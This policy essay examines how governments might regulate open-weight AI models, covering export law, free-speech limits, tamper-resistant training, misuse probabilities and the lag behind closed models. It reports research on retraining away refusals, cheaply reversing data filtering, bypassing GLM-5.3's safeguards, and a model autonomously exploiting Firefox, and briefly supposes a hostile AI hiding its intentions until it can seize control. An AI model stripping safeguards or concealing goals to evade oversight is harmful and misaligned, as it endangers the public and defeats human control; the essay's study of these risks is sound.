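Under the exemption, a company would have needed a licence to send its best weights to one customer in China, but not to release them to the entire world. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for this strange result. The usual justification for the exemption is that requiring a licence for public information is pointless and threatens free discussion. That makes sense for models already released, but it is a weaker argument for models not yet released, because they are not yet public.

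The Commerce Department could change the rule for some weights, as it did in 2020 for printable gun files. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would defeat the purpose of open access by forcing developers to check their customers' identities, and would do little about domestic misuse. Both objections are valid against a rule that covered every open model. A rule for the few models that fail a safety test would leave the rest open, although it still would not stop Americans from misusing the restricted models.

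Restricting imports raises a different problem, because the emergency law behind most American sanctions does not let the president regulate the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly for this reason, and Congress passed the ban that took effect in 2025. Moonshot's American users could argue that weights are informational materials too. A court might reply that people download weights to run them, not to learn from them.

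### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment also limits Congress. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and the withdrawn opinion in the Bernstein encryption case does not settle the question.

The argument that model weights are speech begins with how people use them. Researchers publish weights alongside papers, and others study the weights to learn how a model works. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech even though machines execute it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribe, and reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. Weights could be information in the same sense.

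On the other side, programmers write code that other programmers can read, but an automatic process produced K3's 2.8 trillion numbers, and nobody can find a message by reading them. Almost everyone who downloads them wants to use the model. The Third Circuit's decision on gun files suggests that the answer may depend on the facts. A university that publishes a small model for study has a better claim than a company that publishes one for customers to run.

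Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict them. Judges tolerate laws aimed at what software does more than laws aimed at the ideas it expresses, which is how the studios won the DeCSS case. A rule against publishing models that can carry out complete cyberattacks would be much easier to defend than a rule against models that repeat Beijing's view of Taiwan. Americans also have some right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

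Licensing is harder to defend than punishment after publication, because the publisher has to ask permission first. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court itself to stop a film and got a prompt ruling. The Court has since been more lenient towards permit systems that don't depend on content, such as the one for events in public parks in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not the weights turn out to be speech.

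A fixed deadline, a published standard and a fast appeal would meet most of these concerns and help developers plan. But the deadline carries a particular risk for open-weight models. If the censor missed the deadline for a film, a court could still order cinemas to stop showing it, whereas if testers miss the deadline for a model that proves dangerous, copies will already be in circulation. Congress would have to give testers enough time and staff to finish the work.

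### An agreement with China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the organisations that can now train a frontier model. It would also affect other countries, because many other national models are derived from Chinese ones and their developers depend on new Chinese weights. MacCarthy's proposal for cooperation on a narrow set of dangers would suit both governments' interests better than a general limit on open models, since a criminal with a powerful model can attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American one.

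In the simplest version, each country would promise not to let its developers publish a model until it has passed certain tests. The two governments would have to verify several things.

- **That nobody published an untested model.** This is unusually easy, because a public release is visible to everyone. Arms inspectors have to look for things that a government is hiding.
- **That the tests were honest.** Each side could repeat the other's tests once the weights were public, but by then a false result would have done its damage. Testing in advance would mean letting foreign experts examine an unreleased model, or agreeing on a laboratory that both trust.
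- **That an anonymous leak was not deliberate.** A government could keep its promise officially and let someone post the weights under a false name. Tracing methods work only on models already in a database, so developers would have to deposit a fingerprint of each new model before release.

Neither side would need to inspect secret data centres to enforce a rule about publication. Inspections would be necessary only if the agreement also limited what developers could train or use internally, and hidden training is far harder to detect than a model posted on ModelScope.

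Choosing the tests would be difficult. A good test of whether a model can help make a virus itself contains dangerous knowledge, and a good test of whether it can carry out cyberattacks reveals which flaws the testers know about. Neither government would readily share such tests. They could exchange results and broad methods instead, but each would have to trust the other's account.

Both countries would also be tempted to cheat or withdraw. Chinese companies gain customers by publishing their models, and the US government wants American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. A shared delay of a few months would hurt each side less than a permanent ban, because neither would fall behind the other while it waited. The agreement would weaken as training costs fell and developers in other countries became able to build such models from scratch. The two governments could slow that by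 coordinating their chip controls, but the United States now uses its controls mainly against China.

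## What changes when users hold their own copy

Most internet regulation relies on someone continuing to provide a service. A casino needs a card company to process each payment, and a pirate site needs a host to stay online, so ordering those companies to stop works even if the order comes late. A late order about an open-weight model stops only the people who have not yet downloaded it. Casper and colleagues noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. At that rate, an order issued a month after release would come after more than 3 million downloads, although many of those would be repeat downloads by automated software.

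Files for printing guns or unlocking DVDs also keep working without their authors, but each does only one job. A copy of Kimi K3 can write a different program or message every time its user asks.

### What the developer loses

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 contributors, describes releasing weights as irreversible because nobody can roll back all the existing copies.

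In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone who used the model through its service. If testers found a similar fault in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the company could publish a corrected version, but each holder of a copy would have to hear about it and choose to install it.

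Businesses that build on a faulty model also inherit its faults. A company that has retrained K3 on its own data may have to repeat that work on the corrected version and test its product again. A company that bought software without knowing it contained K3 would not know that the correction applied to it. But a user whose product depends on a particular version never has to accept a change that makes the model worse for that product.

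Developers also can't suspend someone who runs a private copy, because there is no account to close. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that developers can no longer limit how fast someone uses the model or investigate suspected abuse. They also point out that a safety test covers only one set of weights. If users then retrain the model, merge it with others or connect it to new tools, the test provides little evidence about the resulting system. Toh and Jain therefore want the most capable models available only to vetted organisations through controlled access. Their claim that publication forfeits every means of control is right about each downloaded copy but too broad overall, because governments can still give orders to inference providers and cloud companies.

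A developer can at least postpone release. Tse and colleagues describe how Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Zhipu then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, Zhipu could still have decided not to. By early October, someone had altered the model for cyberattacks and uploaded that version to Hugging Face.

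### Use that leaves no trace

People who shared music online revealed their IP addresses by doing so. File-sharing programs offered their songs to strangers, so the record companies' investigators could join the network, note the addresses and ask a court to make internet providers name the people behind them. BitTorrent likewise shows each downloader the addresses of others sharing the file.

Downloading a model leaves similar traces, in a hosting site's records or among the other users of a torrent, but running it does not, because the questions and answers stay on the holder's machine, which needs no internet connection. Someone who receives the files on a hard drive leaves no download record either. This privacy lets a hospital analyse patients' notes without sending them to another company. It also protects someone drafting fraudulent messages, at least until they send them.

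Private use also makes it hard to learn how much harm a model causes. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar models that companies host, and inferring from it what people may be doing with their own copies. This gives some evidence, but it could miss the worst uses, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to leave hosted services. Labels on a model's output do not solve the problem either, because someone who runs the model privately can leave out the hidden mark that an inference provider can add to every picture it generates.

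### Who controls the software

Lessig argued that software can regulate people as law does, but his theory assumed that someone other than the user usually controlled the software. Yahoo's customers could try to disguise their location, but they could not edit the program that estimated which country they were in. Someone who holds a copy of an open-weight model controls both the weights and the programs around them.

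Users who hold their own copy of a model can train away its refusals and switch off the separate filters that developers use to check requests and answers. Many people will leave these safeguards alone, and Tse and colleagues think filters are still worth publishing because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. Retraining a model on harmless material also sometimes weakens its refusals by accident.

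*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive deliberate alteration in 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one model that other researchers had hardened. The study scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully it answered harmful requests, counting only those that kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test. All 21 models could be altered to score above 0.74.

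Most of these models were hundreds of times smaller than K3, and altering a large model requires more computing power and skill. But the House committee's report puts the cost of altering one of Zhipu's large models at a few thousand dollars, which would not deter a serious criminal group. The test also measured whether the models would answer, not whether their answers would help anyone do harm. A model that never refuses can still be harmless if it is not good at anything dangerous. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to behave as dangerously as possible, it reported that the altered models still did not reach its threshold for high capability.

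### Lessig's change of view

Lessig had spent much of his career defending open code. He founded Creative Commons, which writes licences that let people share their work freely, and served on the boards of the EFF and the Free Software Foundation.

Lessig thinks differently about powerful AI models. In an interview with Transformer from about 2024, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he said that open weights "create a unique kind of risk". He compared releasing them to giving away a bomb without necessarily having a way to defuse it. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk but worried about later ones, especially because researchers understood so little about how people could misuse AI or how to control it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) summarises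 his essay for *The Economist*, in which he argued that the risk of misuse must at some point outweigh whatever people can learn from the weights.

Supporters of open models often reply that publishing code made software safer because more people could find and fix its faults. Lessig called this argument "obviously fallacious" and said that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He has a point about the software argument, because most users of an open program want its flaws fixed, while people who want a model's help with a crime have no reason to install a version that refuses. But the bomb comparison is unfair to open-weight models, which have many peaceful uses and can help defenders.

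Although Lessig worried about open models, he thought they might be the only way for much of the developing world to get AI. He said he might stop worrying if chips could switch off dangerous models, if researchers could prevent people from removing safeguards, and if they better understood how to control AI systems. Researchers have since made some progress on safeguards that are hard to remove.

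### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In data filtering, developers remove dangerous material from the text before they train a model on it. If the model never learns that material, a user who holds a copy cannot unlock it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the models, and measured that knowledge with questions about related but less dangerous biology. They first searched every document for a list of suspect terms. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training text. A milder filter passed some of these documents to a second program, which checked whether the content was a problem. The filtering took less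 than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models scored close to chance on the biology questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on general ones. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Less than a tenth as much retraining had defeated safeguards added after training. Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

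In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) concluded that someone could reverse the filtering for less than $100. They based this on the longest retraining attack by O'Brien's team, which had needed about 17 hours on two processors for four attacks, or 8.5 processor-hours each. Maiwald and colleagues rounded this up to 10 hours at $5 an hour, or $50. The original experiment had restored only part of the lost ability, but even if full recovery took ten times as long, it would cost only about $500. Finding suitable text and knowing how to retrain a model are probably greater obstacles than paying for the computing.

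Maiwald and colleagues also filtered the training data of models that work with proteins instead of language. Such models are usually small and openly available, and biologists use them to predict how a change will affect a protein. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with little effect on other proteins. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering may protect large models better, but the largest in the experiment had only 3 billion weights.

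Filtering also fails if the holder supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous material in documents they gave it. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination they tested withstood both retraining and supplied documents.

O'Brien (2026) now thinks that filtering alone is not enough and worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture". When he wrote it, he expected a model to add little for an attacker who already had the relevant documents. By the fall of 2026 he was using AI agents to run his own experiments around the clock, and he found them enormously helpful even though he knew how to write the code himself. He concluded that an attacker with documents could benefit greatly from a model that reads and acts on them.

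Deciding what to remove is also difficult. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computers from knowledge of how to defend them. Much of the worry about K3 and GLM concerns cyberattacks, and a model that could not recognise a security flaw would be a worse programmer.

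Even a careful filter may only reduce what a model learns. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This reduced accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent. On a test where guessing scores 25 percent, a score of 55 percent would fall to 45 percent.

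### Training that resists alteration

Developers can filter dangerous text out of a model's ordinary training data and also train the model to be worse at predicting that text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed text, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting it.

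They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model that had never been filtered.

| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | After filtering and a later attempt to erase the knowledge | After filtering and suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
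| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, recovery took about 20 times as much compute after suppression during training as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But recovery still took little compute. At six operations per weight for each token, retraining the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 processor running at the speed assumed earlier for K3's training would finish in about half a minute.

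That figure somewhat understates the protection, because it is based on predicting medical papers rather than answering medical questions. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on those questions than the model with filtering alone. Nobody has shown that the multiple keeps growing with model size, but if it did, the method could become a serious obstacle for a model like K3, which has more than 2,000 times as many weights.

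Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to retrain. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses the risk that a model may know little about a forbidden subject at release but still learn it quickly. The method simulates later training on the subject to find the parts of the model that would change most. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same training has less effect, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

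Such methods have a poor record once outsiders test them. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, but other researchers usually break them within several hundred. The five hardened models in Hossain and colleagues' test failed along with the other models. Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it burdensome.

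### Removable parts

Filtering takes dangerous knowledge away from everyone, including researchers who need it to develop vaccines. Modular training is meant to keep the knowledge in a separate part of the model, so the developer can remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a small, separate group of weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject, such as viruses. The model's general weights learn from ordinary text as usual, but they learn from text about viruses only some of the time. The virus module always learns from that text, so most of the specialised knowledge collects there, and deleting the module removes it.

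In their most realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can keep or delete each module, so one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

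The models also resisted retraining about as well as filtered ones, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues' longest test. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power would recover part of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, adds that the company has not used the method in any of its products and that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate.

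*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that already consist of many experts, as K3 does. Its method steers dangerous knowledge into a few experts, which the developer removes before release. This could suit the way companies build large models, and it gives them a commercial reason to cooperate, because they could sell access to the complete version. However, anyone who stole that version would get the dangerous knowledge too.

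Another approach might also let developers keep two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words or passages from training data instead of whole documents. It suggests that a developer could later train the missing knowledge back into a private version at reasonable cost, but that doing so would remain expensive for an attacker. This depends on the attacker having less data, money and skill than the developer, so the method would protect better against an individual than against a government.

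None of these methods can repair models that are already public, and they work only if developers choose to use them or governments require them to. A rule that made developers test their models against retraining before release would show which safeguards last, if the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would.

### How released models age

A downloaded copy keeps working, but it becomes less valuable as better models appear. Most businesses will eventually replace K3, just as they replace other software. If its successors have better safeguards, the share of people using a model with weaker ones will fall without anyone having to recall the old copies.

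Defenders may also have better tools than the people using open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects this lead to continue, which would give society the preparation time that Lambert values. The essay applies this argument mainly to AI systems that might try to take power themselves, and treats deliberate misuse by people as more troubling.

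How quickly a copy's danger fades depends on what the model can do. A copy that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix those flaws, though some hospitals and factories run unpatched machines for years. Scams that fooled people in 2026 may be familiar by 2028. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus stays dangerous much longer, because the biology doesn't change and only better vaccines, treatments or controls on materials would make it less useful. Holders can improve an old copy by retraining it or connecting it to newer tools.

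For people who want a downloadable model, K3 will become obsolete only when somebody publishes a better one, which may also be more dangerous. If governments stopped all further releases, K3 would remain among the best downloadable models for longer, but the greatest danger from open weights would grow more slowly.

Developers often defend a release by pointing out that it adds little to the risk from models already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each release raised the risk by 7 percent, ten releases would nearly double it, even though each could look acceptable compared with the one before.

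### What a model cannot supply

Many crimes still depend on companies that governments can regulate. Someone who uses a private copy of a model to write fraudulent messages has to send them through an email or telephone network, persuade a victim to answer, and find a way to receive the money. Banks were the weak point for sellers who advertised through spam, and better messages from an AI model would not have helped those sellers find another bank. A criminal who attacks a company's computers has to connect to them, which gives the company a chance to notice.

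Bengio and colleagues list measures of this kind. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes stolen passwords less useful. Dividing a network into parts limits how far an intruder can go, and offline backups let a victim recover without paying a ransom. For biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can check customers and screen their orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work the same way whether the attacker used K3, a closed model or no AI at all.

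These measures also have gaps. Someone who makes a sexual image of a real person at home may need only a photograph and a suitable model, and a platform can intervene only if the image is shared. AI may also reduce an attacker's dependence on other people, for instance by doing work that once required an accomplice who might have talked to the police. An attacker who wants dangerous DNA needs just one supplier that does not screen its orders. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms involving AI.

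## When a few evaders can cause most of the harm

The harm from piracy, spam and illegal gambling is roughly proportional to their volume. If a block halves the number of pirated films people watch, it also roughly halves the harm, even though many viewers get around it. But a single successful biological attack or major cyberattack could do enormous damage, however many other attempts fail. The formula for remaining use is therefore a poor guide to the danger from such attacks.

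### The arithmetic of a single success

Suppose 50 groups want to carry out a mass-casualty attack with help from an open-weight model, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of at least one success is 64 percent. Partial enforcement works well in this case if it deters groups at random. If a rule deters 90 percent of them, five remain, and the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent.

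It works much less well if the groups differ in skill. If 45 of them are amateurs with a 0.1 percent chance of success each, and the other five are skilled, with a 20 percent chance each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁴⁵ × 0.8⁵, or 69 percent.

| What changes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A rule deters all 45 amateurs | 67% |
| A rule deters the five skilled groups | 4% |
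| Better defences halve every group's chance | 42% |
| A new model raises each amateur's chance to 2% | 87% |

Deterring the 45 amateurs removes 90 percent of the attackers, as the random rule did, but almost none of the risk. Rules for hosting sites and cloud companies tend to have this effect, because well-organised groups can get around them.

Such rules can still be worth having if amateurs gain most from the model. In the last row of the table, the new model adds 18 percentage points to the risk by making amateurs more capable, and a rule that kept it from them would remove all of that increase. If the model had helped only the skilled groups, the same rule would have achieved almost nothing. A government therefore needs to know who would use a model and how much it would help them, as well as how many people a rule would deter.

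Developers often test models without making clear what kind of attacker they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that they describe the attacker before they start, including technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A test might show that a model adds little for a state laboratory and a lot for a biology student, or the reverse.

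The figures above are invented, and real attackers are not independent. Others may copy a method that works for one group, but governments will tighten security after the first attack.

### Deepfakes, fraud and routine hacking

Sexual deepfakes mostly resemble piracy. Each image harms the person it depicts, so preventing half of them prevents roughly half the harm. However, one determined stalker is enough to hurt a particular victim. Open-weight models contribute a lot through the ready-made tools on Civitai and Hugging Face, and many users are casual enough that removing the tools would deter them.

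The total harm from fraud is also the sum of many smaller harms, but a few large operations may send a big share of the messages, so deterring half the fraudsters would not necessarily halve the fraud. It is less clear how much open-weight models add to the harm. A request for a polite email from a bank looks innocent, and a closed model will often write one too. The main advantage of a private copy to a fraudster is that no developer can notice thousands of similar requests and close the account. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI use in scams, blackmail and sexual images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

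Most of the harm from routine hacking, such as stealing passwords or locking up a company's files for ransom, also comes from repeated attacks. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), security researchers worried in June that GLM-5.2 would make automated attacks much cheaper. The model rivalled leading closed models at working independently and cost about half as much to run.

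Researchers at Epoch AI tested its successor, GLM-5.3, on a real target. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's open code before users receive them, so an attacker can read a fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have it yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 did this on its own. It built a web page that stole a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. The method worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing.

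A beginner would have needed more than $1,000, because Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google Chrome without breaking it. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. An attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

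Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through inference providers, the companies that sell access to it, and none of the providers' safeguards stopped them. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's own safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They ran these tests at Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Inference providers could therefore do much more to hinder unskilled hackers than they do now.

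### Major cyberattacks

A single cyberattack can do damage on a much larger scale. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. A rule that deterred thousands of ordinary criminals would not have prevented the attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against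 Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, also found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set.

Open-weight models have improved since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot had told customers that K3.1 Pro would be less useful for hacking, and Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5, one of the strongest closed models of June.

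These results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run bank. The ranges that AISI described in July had no defenders watching for intruders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. But many schools, hospitals and small companies have nobody watching either.

The most capable attackers are states, and those with expert hackers could attack without open-weight models. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. The spies used Anthropic's closed model. The consultancy adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in another Asian country. Open-weight models give states with expert hackers some speed and privacy. They probably add more for criminal groups that have money and a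 motive but few skilled people. In the earlier arithmetic, the models could move some of the 45 amateurs into the skilled group of five.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best example of a threat where one success could cause most of the harm, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond its target. Few people have tried to use them, and most have failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, it used a harmless strain and killed nobody. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory.

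AI might provide the practical advice that Aum's scientists lacked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. Open-weight models are not far behind. Zhang cites an OpenAI test of such practical knowledge in which the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed o3 model, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

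None of these tests involved making a weapon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and skills that people learn by doing. A model that explains a failed experiment helps with the skills, but it cannot supply a laboratory. The most likely users are therefore a small number of people who already have some training or access. A rule that deters casual users would barely affect them, and companies that screen DNA orders might do more to stop them.

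### The lag behind closed models

Because open-weight models trail closed ones, the developers of closed models usually discover a dangerous ability before everyone can download it. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the lag in cyber abilities was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It tested each model on its cyber ranges and on 70 short tasks, from work a data analyst could do to problems requiring more than ten years' experience. It then compared each open-weight model's release date with that of a closed model that had performed about as well.

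Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar lag of six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch counted back from October, when it made the comparison, while AISI counted from the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of four to five months.

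| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 |
| Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

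In July, AISI did not know whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that closed models had made in April. The open-weight model K3.1 Pro has since matched it, and AISI now thinks the gap between closed and open-weight models has broadly held. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two closed models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest range every time they completed a run. If the gap holds again, anyone might be able to download a model with this ability in the first half of 2027.

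### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive, so few organisations can build them, but a fixed ability gets cheaper every year, until a model that has it can run on a gaming computer.

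Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to permanently stop a fixed ability from spreading would be oppressive and ineffective. But she supports limited delays because they give defenders time to prepare. Better forecasts would also give them more time by letting them start earlier.

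The buffer has already been useful in cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before criminals had a comparable model. Zhipu's security checks delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by only about two weeks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That may be enough time to fix an urgent flaw in one program, but not to install the fix at every hospital that uses it.

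Finding flaws helps only if people fix them, and an attacker may need just one that they missed. Suppose a hospital's network has ten flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding each. The chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. Fixing five of the flaws reduces it only to 83 percent, and fixing nine reduces it to 30 percent. A delay long enough to fix all ten therefore helps much more than one long enough to fix five.

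Defenders could use the months in several ways. Ament and colleagues advise software companies to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then ship them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still far longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3's fastest attack took. Toner suggests building the best models into widely used security software before attackers have anything as good, training the companies that run critical infrastructure, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend such help to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which cannot afford a security team.

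Biological defences take longer to build. A government can require DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers fairly soon and can stockpile masks within months, but a universal flu vaccine could take many years. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If the necessary defence takes five years to build, delaying a model's release by five months provides only a small part of the time needed.

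Toner admits that the whole approach could fail if AI advances very fast or if infrastructure companies change too slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour preparing society over restricting models, partly because a single technical advance that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions. They concede that the American government is not good at the patient work this requires. Announcing a new restriction on a few AI companies is much easier than improving security in thousands of hospitals.

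### Waiting for the first attack

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks open-weight models probably won't remain legal forever but would not try to ban them now. He argues that the public resists precautions until a disaster happens and then demands drastic action, so people who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers that would give no warning. His main example is a hostile AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to take over.

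Alexander expects criminal use of open-weight models to give plenty of warning. If hackers do billions of dollars of damage, governments will act long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups killed no one, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He thinks the first small AI-assisted attack will cause a panic and a ban.

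Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism may be too rare for a small attack to provide a warning before a much deadlier one. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If each took three months, there would be 27 months in which a small attack could serve as a warning. With an average of one attempt every two years, the chance of no attempt in that time is e^(−27/24), or 32 percent. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more common too. If it doubled their frequency, the chance of no warning would fall to 11 percent, which is still high for an attack that could kill thousands.

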